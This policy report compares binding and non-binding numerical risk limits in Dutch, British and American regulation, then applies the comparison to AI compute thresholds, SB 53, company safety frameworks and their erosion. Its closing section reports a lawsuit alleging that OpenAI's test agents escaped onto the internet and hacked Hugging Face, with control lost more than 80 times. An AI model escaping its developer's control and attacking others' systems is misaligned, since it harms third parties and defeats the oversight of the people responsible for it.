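The committee also asked the FAA to consider higher limits for launches. It argued that the current limits are more than 15 years old and push operators to launch over the sea, which concentrates the risk to ships. The FAA had suggested another approach that combined a yearly risk budget for the whole industry with limits based on how much a rocket can carry. A yearly budget would address the growth in launches, which the current limits do not account for, but the committee could not agree on any approach.

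The same risk limits were still in force in mid-August 2026. An August 2025 executive order had called for faster launch approvals, and in July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would let it waive requirements under 13 mostly environmental statutes (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026, *Cleared for Launch*). Walsh reports that public-safety requirements would stay in place.

### Where one in a billion came from

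The usual derivation of the airliner figure starts from the accident record of earlier jets, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse. They could not easily add up the risk from every system on an aircraft, so they assumed that about 100 different failures could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

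1 in 1 million × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The figure of 100 was an arbitrary round number. The result still became the standard in both America and Europe, alongside looser figures for less serious failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its latest rule on the subject, sets out the categories:

| Type of failure | Possible effects | Term in the regulation | Figure in guidance, per flight hour |
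|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, distress to passengers, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The 1988 circular had only one category below catastrophic. A working group's 2002 draft split that category in two, and manufacturers followed the draft for two decades before the FAA formally adopted the split. This is a form of hardening, since the draft had even less legal force than a finished circular.

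The regulation defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. If 500 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour has a 3% chance of ever happening. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance is about 45%, and it is hard to say that nobody should expect the failure. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore too lenient for a best-selling aircraft if the regulation is taken literally.

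One likely reason to keep the figure out of the regulation is that nobody can check it directly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours, so a binding figure would invite disputes that no test could settle. The FAA also describes the main system-safety regulation as performance-based, meaning it states the required result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. Guidance is also easier to revise. Bombardier and Garmin wanted even the verbal definitions kept in guidance for that reason, but the FAA put them in the regulation.

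### How manufacturers show compliance

A manufacturer first lists what could go wrong with each system and classifies each failure by its worst effects. It then works out which combinations of faults could cause each failure and how likely they are. If two faults are independent, it can multiply their probabilities. It must also look for a common cause, such as a fire that destroys both a system and its backup, because multiplying would then give far too low a probability.

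The regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. This is a sensible safeguard when the calculated probabilities are too small to verify.

The one-in-a-billion figure and the ban on single failures apply only to failures classified as catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified unintended activation of the software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly, so neither protection applied. Accident investigators had already recommended in 2014 that the FAA make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The circular that accompanied the 2024 rule contains guidance on this.

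### The numbers in the 2024 rule

The 2024 rule did write some numbers into the regulations. The most important concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a backup system can fail unnoticed and is out of action 1% of the time, while the main system fails once in 10 million flight hours:

0.01 × 1 in 10 million = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The design meets the circular's figure, but on one flight in a hundred, one more failure would cause a catastrophe. Where two failures could together cause a catastrophe, the combined probability of the latent ones may no longer exceed 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer could meet this limit by having airlines inspect the backup more often. It must also show that extra protection is impractical and that, once the latent failure has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote".

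The rule also requires that, if a flight control jams, the combined probability of further failures that could prevent a safe landing not exceed 1 in 1,000. If a system failure that affects the structure happens more than once in 1,000 flight hours, the structure must keep a safety factor of 1.5 for the rest of the flight.

These figures are much easier to check than one in a billion, because inspections and service records can show whether a part fails once in 1,000 hours. They also met less resistance than an entirely new limit might have, because European rules already contained very similar requirements and manufacturers selling aircraft there had to comply.

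The FAA had proposed a broader limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even when a disaster required four or five separate failures. Other companies and foreign regulators wanted the FAA to match the European rule, which had no such limit. The FAA moved the figure to its advisory circular, where it is one possible way to comply.

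### Waivers, revisions and courts

A launch company needs a formal waiver to exceed its limit, and the FAA can grant one only if it finds that the waiver is in the public interest and will not jeopardise public safety or national security. Because waiver notices are published, readers can easily count departures and see when a limit no longer matches practice. An aircraft manufacturer does not need a waiver to depart from the circular, because it can propose another way to meet the regulation. Most discussion of such proposals takes place in technical files that the public does not see, so the absence of waivers is little evidence of how strictly the FAA applies the one-in-a-billion figure.

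The launch number changed and the airliner number did not because the FAA kept each in line with a different outside standard, not because of their legal force. The FAA raised the launch limit after the Air Force and NASA had raised theirs. In the 2024 airliner rule, it repeatedly changed its proposals to match European requirements so that manufacturers would not have to certify the same aircraft in two ways. A looser American figure for catastrophic failures would do little for a company that also had to satisfy European regulators.

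In both fields, changing the method can matter as much as changing the number. Adding ships to the risk calculation tightened the launch limit, and rounding loosened it. For launches, the number is in the regulation, but the detailed methods are often in guidance, such as the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024). For airliners, the main number and much of the method are both in guidance, so the FAA can change either without amending the regulation.

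The two numbers would also play different roles in court. A launch with a risk above 1 in 10,000 and no waiver breaches the regulation, and an opponent of a waiver could argue that the FAA misapplied the three statutory conditions. The circular is advisory and cannot be breached, so a court would have to ask whether a failure was "extremely improbable", with the one-in-a-billion figure as evidence of what the FAA normally accepts. The current legal dispute about launches concerns the environmental waivers instead. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, argues that Congress never gave the FAA power to set aside 13 statutes for a whole industry.

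## How the binding and non-binding numbers fared

The table compares twelve numbers from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The first five are binding limits, and the other seven have less legal force. Risks are per year unless otherwise stated.

| Number | Legal form and years | Changes to the number | Changes to method or scope | Exemptions | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch individual risk: 1 in a million | Limit since 2004 | None | One prescribed method and program | Three-year exception; risk areas; more in draft | No known challenge to the number |
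| British radiation doses: 20 and 1 mSv | Limit; these figures since 2000 | Replaced limits of 50 and 5 mSv | None proposed | None added by recent reforms | No known ruling |
| US radiation doses: 50 and 1 mSv | Limit since 1991 | None | Proposal would end the duty to go lower | Planned special exposures; more proposed | No known ruling |
| US ban on additives that cause cancer: zero | Statute since 1958 | None | Congress removed pesticide residues in 1996 | Long extensions for old dyes | Courts enforced it literally in 1987 and 1992 |
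| US rocket launches: 1 in 10,000 expected casualties per launch | Limit; this figure since 2016 | Replaced three limits of 30 in a million | Rounding since 2016; ships since 2020 | Several waivers | No known ruling |
| US air pollution: 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | Presumptive limit since 1989 | None | Higher estimate for ethylene oxide in 2016 | 202 facilities since 2025 | EPA won in 2008; exemptions undecided |
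| US workplace cancer: 1 in 1,000 per working life | Benchmark from a 1980 court opinion | None | None known | None needed | Courts struck down rules that lacked a finding of significant risk |
| US reactor safety goals: 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million | Policy goal since 1986 | None | Staff use simpler substitutes | None needed | A similar policy failed to settle a licensing case in 1989 |
| Dutch group risk: 0.001/N² | Guidance value, 2004 to 2023 | Dropped | Attention areas replaced it | None needed | Amsterdam lost in 2024 |
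| British tolerability levels: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | Guidance since 1988 | None since 2001 | Extended from nuclear power to all work | None needed | Britain won a case about the underlying duty in 2007 |
| British nuclear objectives: 0.02 mSv for the public | Guidance since 1992 | Worker figures cut in 2006; increases proposed in 2026 | Draft tells inspectors to stop at the level | None needed | No known ruling |
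| US airliner design: 1 in a billion per flight hour | Guidance since at least 1988 | None | Related limits added to the regulations in 2024 | None needed | No known ruling |

### How often the numbers changed

If legal force makes a number less likely to change, binding limits should change less often than the others. Since 2001, one of the five binding limits has changed (the limit for rocket launches), as have two of the other seven numbers (the Dutch group-risk value and the British nuclear objectives). The rate is lower for binding limits, but it would be higher if the count began a year earlier, when Britain tightened its binding dose limits.

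Whether a number is binding seems to affect how officials relax it more than whether they do. They can depart from guidance in a particular case without an exemption. To relax a binding limit without changing the figure, they have to write exceptions or narrow its scope. They have done or proposed this for four of the five binding limits, all except the British dose limits so far. Counting only changes to the figures would therefore make binding limits look more secure than they are.

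The Dutch government also kept its one-in-a-million limit for chemical plants intact by not applying it to hazards that would have been expensive to fix. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021), in *Living with Legacy Risk*, explain why the norm for earthquakes in Groningen is ten times looser. Meeting the stricter limit would have required the government to demolish houses and build new ones, so it borrowed one in 100,000 from flood policy. Ministers had chosen that figure in 2013 because they thought lower flood risks would cost too much. Yet the country was then spending about 0.15% of its national income on flood defences, and the commission that planned them after the 1953 flood had considered 0.5% reasonable.

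The same history shows that a limit can outlast part of the reasoning behind it. In the 1980s, officials based the one-in-a-million figure partly on an estimate that the average resident had a one-in-10-million yearly risk of drowning in a flood. Ale and colleagues think that estimate was too low. In response to the newer flood calculations, the government set a separate flood norm and did not change the limit for chemical plants.

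### Lawsuits and site disputes

The table suggests that binding limits draw fewer lawsuits than non-binding numbers, even though a company gains more by overturning a limit than by overturning advice. Of the five binding limits, only the Delaney clause on food additives has known court rulings on the number itself. For five of the seven other numbers, courts have ruled on the number or on a closely related duty or policy. Binding limits may draw fewer lawsuits because a clear limit leaves less to argue about, or because companies adjust their plans before anyone sues, as Albemarle did in Amsterdam.

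Binding limits seem to settle more disputes about particular sites than non-binding guidance does. The individual limit kept Albemarle's risk contour off the hotel site, and the launch limit let the FAA suspend Starship tests. The ruling on group risk, however, left the dispute over Amsterdam's homes undecided.

British planning around fuel depots shows how limited the effect of advice can be. In December 2005 a large explosion and fire destroyed much of the Buncefield oil depot north of London. When the depot opened about 40 years earlier, there were few houses and no commercial buildings nearby, but both were later built around it, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008). Local councils decided what could be built, and the safety regulators could only advise them. The Board wanted calculations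 for each site and national guidance on tolerable societal risk, but it still thought councils should decide.

A binding limit might not have kept those buildings away either. Planning advice for such depots did not account for a violent explosion, because nobody in the industry or at the regulator had thought a large vapour cloud explosion was credible. A legal contour based on the same assumptions would have been too small.

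### A prescribed calculation and a funded remedy

The Dutch individual limit came with a prescribed method and public money for removing existing breaches. Either may have helped the limit survive as much as its legal status did.

The prescribed method ended most arguments about models. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that Dutch companies and authorities need about 250 risk calculations a year. The law lets an operator propose a better model than the official one, but in five years only two did. One request lacked the necessary information. The other was for a gas-fire model that predicted shorter flames and so a smaller risk contour, and the institute was willing to accept it if competitors could use it too. Few operators applied partly because the conditions are hard to meet, as they require the operator to validate the new model and share it.

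Prescribing the method also has drawbacks. Because the failure frequencies are fixed, a company that inspects its tanks more often may get little or no credit for it. By 2013 the software had also fallen behind the international version, because every update required a change in the law and a survey of its effects on building land. *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2014) describes the fixed method as a risk in itself and calls for land-use decisions to take account of more than the calculated figure.

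Cost also mattered. The government could afford to separate homes from a limited number of chemical plants, and it paid for some of that work. Doing the same for the roughly 200,000 houses in the Groningen earthquake area would have been expensive, and the government chose a looser number there.

The dose limits don't fit this explanation easily, because they have lasted without any comparable public fund. But they rely less on a prescribed calculation, since instruments can measure radiation directly. Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003) made this point in *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection*, when they advised the Dutch government against a general "risk dose" for workers. Most workplace dangers depend on what the worker does, and instruments can't measure them.

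The airliner figure contradicts the explanation more directly. It has lasted since at least 1988, even though nobody can measure a risk of one in a billion per hour, manufacturers have much freedom in how they calculate it, and no public fund pays for safer designs. The matching European standard probably helped. A prescribed calculation probably matters most when two parties with opposite interests, such as a factory and a housing developer, argue over the same piece of land.

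### When it pays to fix the answer in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives a more general account, from legal economics, of why a prescribed number can be worth the effort of setting it. It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does this before people act. With a standard, such as "reasonably practicable", people have to predict what a court or regulator will later decide. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it makes most sense when the same question comes up often.

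How quickly a national calculation method pays for itself depends on how often it is used. In an invented example, a method costs 5 million euros and saves 50,000 euros in disputes per use, so it recovers its cost after 100 uses. At the Dutch rate of 250 calculations a year, that takes about five months. A regulator that assessed two reactor designs per decade would need 500 years.

Rules also misclassify some cases. The Delaney clause banned dyes with trivial risks but missed some pesticides that were more dangerous.

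Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is different from the distinction between binding and non-binding numbers. The British duty to reduce risk is a binding standard, and so is the airliner regulation, which says "extremely improbable" without giving a figure. In both cases guidance supplies a number in advance, which gives companies some of the predictability of a rule. How well this works depends on whether officials keep to the number, and companies can seldom force them to.

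### How guidance drifts

The British nuclear targets are the clearest example of guidance that hardened for years before the regulator, ONR, proposed to loosen it. Confusion about the targets' legal status spread beyond the industry. The glossary in NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* describes the Basic Safety Level as "usually a legal upper limit", although only two of those levels are legal limits.

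Guidance can also soften a binding duty. Britain's regulations on major accident hazards (COMAH) require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent accidents, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats this as equivalent to a duty to take reasonable measures. HSE also moved away from calculation while the Dutch were making it compulsory. Ale and colleagues report that in 2005 Britain removed a specific requirement for quantitative risk assessment from its Safety Case Regulations. The Dutch chose their single program a year later.

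Other guidance has hardly changed. The airliner figure and HSE's main tolerability levels are the same as in 2001. The NRC's two health objectives have not changed since 1986, but its staff began using the safety goals to screen out new requirements. Guidance therefore drifts more in how people use it than in its published figures, and outsiders find these changes in use hard to follow.

### When a court treats guidance as a rule

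Guidance can lose its protection from lawsuits once officials start to enforce it. In the leading American example, the EPA issued a regulation in 1992 that required regular pollution monitoring at factories and power stations. In 1998 it published a 19-page guidance document in which it told states to review their monitoring requirements and add stricter ones where necessary. Electricity companies and industry groups sued. The EPA replied that the document was not binding and that no court could review it.

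In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument (Randolph, 2000). The court judged whether guidance was binding by how the agency used it. Guidance is binding in practice if headquarters treats it as controlling in the field, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if companies and states have reason to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. The EPA's document ended with a disclaimer that it was only guidance. The court called this "boilerplate" because the EPA had added the same words to all its guidance since 1991, and found that the rest of the text "reads like a ukase" (a decree).

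The companies then won on the merits. The 1992 regulation seemed to add monitoring only where an existing standard had no regular monitoring, but the guidance let states add to monitoring that was already regular. The EPA had in effect amended its own regulation, which it could not do without public notice and comment. Randolph also cited an earlier ruling that changing how an agency measures compliance can make the limit itself stricter. The same reasoning would apply to a risk limit if an agency used guidance to change the assumed failure frequencies.

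Two years later, in *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to guidance on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The document's wording bound both applicants and the EPA, so this time the court did not need to examine the agency's behaviour.

Guidance that relaxes a requirement may be harder to challenge in court. The D.C. Circuit (2017) dismissed a challenge to EPA provisions that made it slightly easier for projects to meet limits on airborne particles. The court held that the provisions for larger particles bound nobody, and the challengers could not show that the change for smaller particles was likely to harm them. It therefore did not consider whether the EPA had broken the Clean Air Act. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible because a company can point to the cost of complying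 when guidance becomes binding, while a neighbour often cannot prove harm from a small relaxation.

An agency that wants to keep its guidance out of court has to let people depart from it, so it cannot count on them to follow it. The D.C. Circuit (2019) also admitted that courts and commentators had not found a predictable way to tell when guidance is really a rule. British and Dutch courts do not apply this American test, so it is little help in judging whether operators could have challenged the nuclear objectives in Britain.

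### Similar results in Britain and the Netherlands

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale 2005) compared the Netherlands, which has binding risk limits, with Britain, which uses non-binding ones. Land use and levels of risk were very similar despite the countries' very different legal systems, a result Ale called surprising. If binding limits made people much safer, risks near chemical plants should have been lower in the Netherlands.

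Legal force appears to add little to average safety. Its value would then lie mainly in predictability. A Dutch developer can tell from a risk contour whether the municipality must refuse permission for a house, while Ale and colleagues complain that under the British approach everything stays open to negotiation, even after a decision.

But Britain also has a binding duty, and uses the numbers to help apply it. According to Rimington and colleagues, Britain relies on that duty to reduce risks and does not use its tolerability limits for precise control. They also suggest that the Dutch tend to treat a calculated risk as an objective fact, while the British see it as the product of a particular model. Ale's result therefore suggests that a binding duty can work about as well as a binding number. It is not evidence that guidance works on its own, and the British approach needs a regulator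 with enough expertise and authority to challenge companies.

The timing weakens the comparison further. The Dutch adopted their decree in May 2004, less than a year before Ale's article came out. Most of the housing and industry that Ale could compare dated from the years when the one-in-a-million figure was Dutch policy but not yet law. The similarity may show only that two countries with competent planners and non-binding numbers got similar results.

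Legal force could also matter more for existing risks than for new development. The Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* explains that the Dutch criteria cover both existing and new situations, while the British planning criteria cover new development near existing plants. Dutch law set a deadline for dealing with homes that were already too close to a plant. Ale and colleagues argue that British regulators can leave an existing risk in place if reducing it would be impracticable.

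Comparisons between countries give mixed results. INERIS and RIVM's *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* applied French and Dutch methods to the same fictitious site and got similar risk results, even though the rules and technical assumptions differed. The study compared calculations, not what authorities then allowed people to build. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* (2025), Schaerlaekens, an official in the Flemish government, sees large variations between countries in the risks they accept.

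### Few cases and uneven comparisons

Twelve numbers are too few to separate the effect of legal force from the regimes' other differences, and the numbers are not all independent. For example, HSE's tolerability levels shaped the British nuclear objectives, and the FAA followed the Air Force.

The court outcomes are especially hard to compare. American groups can often challenge a regulation as soon as an agency issues it. The Dutch cases depended on whether an authority had explained a particular decision, and British courts usually judge what an employer did. If no court has ruled against a number, it may be legally sound, or nobody may have had the right, money or reason to challenge it.

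Countries differ in much more than whether their risk limits are binding. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews eight theories, ranging from how experts read the evidence to national culture. One of its examples is pesticides in drinking water. The European Union applies the same very low limit to almost all of them, while the United States sets a limit for each pesticide based on its toxicity and the costs and benefits. Both sets of limits are binding, so legal form cannot explain the difference.

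Perhaps the most serious problem with comparing binding and non-binding numbers is that governments may write a number into law only when few people object to it. If so, binding numbers last because they were easy to accept, and their legal status adds little. The British dose limits caused little trouble because modern plants operate far below them. The Dutch government adopted a figure of one in a million for chemical plants partly because it did not expect excessive costs, and chose looser figures where costs were higher. In the United States, industry objections helped keep the NRC's health objectives out of the regulations for advanced reactors. The Delaney clause is a partial exception, since it stayed in force for dyes despite decades of objections.

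A better test would follow one number before and after it became law. The Dutch limit on individual risk comes closest, since it was one in a million in both the 1989 policy and the 2004 decree. The decree added deadlines for removing existing breaches, and within a few years the government had also prescribed how to calculate the risk. But the Enschede explosion had just made safety near hazardous businesses a national political issue, and the government was willing to pay for improvements, so some of them might have happened even if the limit had never become law.

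## The legal force of today's AI thresholds

AI laws and company policies contain many numbers, but none of them caps the probability of harm, as the Dutch limit of one in a million does. Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers, harm definitions determine which disasters count, and capability thresholds determine when a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Courts and regulators therefore have to judge AI risk by other means.

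### Compute thresholds decide whom the law covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The developer can argue under Article 52 that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a full new law.

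California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and a developer cannot rebut it. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block's alert *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. The act's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

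A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter (an adjustable value in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For an illustrative model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model at all.

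The 2004 Dutch decree similarly used a threshold to decide which refrigeration plants it covered, including those with more than 400 kg of ammonia. It then applied a risk limit to those plants, whereas the AI laws set no numerical limit that applies once their thresholds are met.

A compute threshold can also weaken without being changed. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, then in a little over three years a developer could match a model just above California's threshold using a tenth of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend any updates to the definitions every year.

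### Harm definitions decide what counts

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

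The old Dutch group-risk formula paired each number of deaths with a maximum frequency. California's definition sets a number of deaths but no frequency, and only the word "material" indicates how likely the harm has to be. The definition also misses harm that builds up in small steps. A hundred separate incidents that each killed five people would cause 500 deaths, but none would count as catastrophic under the law.

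### What companies say about tolerable risk

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks that they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and these contain capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI, for example, is a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most companies use vaguer phrases such as "meaningful uplift", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the research group SaferAI.

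The team drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

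Companies scored worse on defining how much risk is tolerable. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Some companies described the harm they want to avoid. For misuse, xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company gave the probability at which such a harm becomes unacceptable, or set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model.

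The scores measure what a company wrote, so a careless company with a detailed document can outscore a careful one with a short document. They also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding about probability is more secure because it depends only on whether a framework contains a probability figure.

### No enacted cap on probability

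As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a limit on the probability of catastrophic harm from AI, although researchers have proposed some. New York's legislature came closer in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's standard did not specify a probability, and the state later replaced it with disclosure rules closer to California's.

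| Number | What it measures | Who set it | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Computation used in training | EU legislators | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| 10²⁶ operations (California) | Computation used in training | State legislators | The model counts as a frontier model |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion (California) | Harm from one incident | State legislators | A material risk of this harm counts as catastrophic |
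| More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion (xAI) | Harm from misuse | The company | The harm is beyond what the company says it will tolerate |
| Five times the 2024 pace of progress (OpenAI) | Capability | The company | The company promises to halt development until it has adequate safeguards |

Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people. That is 0.06 expected deaths, 600 times the limit on expected casualties for an American rocket launch. SB 53 would require a large developer to assess the risk and follow its own framework, but would not forbid the release.

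Expert disagreement about how to measure these risks is one obstacle to a cap. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. Legislators can count operations and deaths without resolving this disagreement.

### The EU Code lets companies set their own criteria

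The EU has gone furthest in requiring developers to decide how much risk they will accept. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter requires companies that sign to define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

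The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must also justify its criteria and leave a safety margin. It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

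The Code therefore has a stopping rule, but each company decides where to stop. One signatory could set its top tier for biological weapons at a model that helps a novice, and another at a model that helps a trained scientist. Both could comply if they justified their choices, although the Commission's AI Office could dispute their reasons.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Act lets developers rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties until Europe has a harmonised standard, and those that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The FAA's advisory circular on airliners is also an optional way to show compliance, but unlike the Code, it gives every manufacturer the same figure.

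A signatory's criteria do not become law, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. But a signatory that ignored its own tiers would find it hard to argue that it had met the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a developer breaks its own framework in California

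SB 53 gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must then comply with that framework. Only California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations, of up to $1 million each. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

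Whether a company violates its promise depends heavily on the wording. Suppose one company promises not to release a model unless fewer than 1% of attempts to get weapons advice from it succeed. If its tests find a rate of 4% and it releases the model anyway, that is a fairly clear violation. A second company, which wrote in its framework that it "may consider further safeguards as appropriate", could release an identical model with the same test result and probably break no promise. The law thus makes precise promises more dependable but gives companies a reason to avoid them. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

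Early accusations against OpenAI under SB 53 illustrate the problem. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that the company had broken its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law and that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The dispute was over whether the framework required extra safeguards for any model with high cyber capability, or only for one that could also work on its own for long periods. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026). Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under the law.

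A company can also avoid breaking a commitment in its framework by changing the commitment first. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it sets no standard for those reasons. By contrast, when Amsterdam departed from the Dutch guide value for group risk, a court could decide that the city's reasons were inadequate.

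### Erosion in company frameworks

Frameworks are only a few years old, but they already show most of the forms of erosion found in older safety regimes. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

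Google DeepMind also now allows itself to justify a release by how little risk it adds to that of competitors' models. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 5 in 1,000 once a rival releases an unprotected model. A second company's model then raises it to 5.5 in 1,000. The risk is now 4.5 in 1,000 higher than it would be without AI, but the second company can say that it added only 0.5 in 1,000. If every company reasons this way, the total can keep rising even though each increase looks small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore them.

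Enforcement has gaps too. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. Some of these changes may have been reasonable corrections, or may have affected only what the companies publish, but Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders could seldom tell because the companies did not explain the changes.

### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

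Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did explain the most prominent change. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2, from May 2025, committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

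Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In its announcement, the company also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold and that governments had been slow to act. It doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. In the new version, Anthropic promises regular risk reports and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals. It also separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

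Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seen a draft and told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign. Painter thought methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities, and worried that, without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The change is erosion in the sense used here, because Anthropic removed a condition under which it had promised to stop. How much protection the public lost is less certain, because Version 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The old promise was therefore closer to a presumptive limit than to a binding one. Competition is a serious argument against one developer pausing alone, but not against a law that stops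 every developer at the same point. The argument from unclear tests is weaker, since uncertainty could equally be a reason to stop earlier.

California probably could not have enforced the old pause commitment under SB 53. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the document the Attorney General can enforce, although misleading the public about them could still break other laws.

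### What California is asking a court to decide

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, beginning the biggest test so far of how a court handles AI risk without a numerical limit. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

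California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint's title page cites the laws on those two subjects but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

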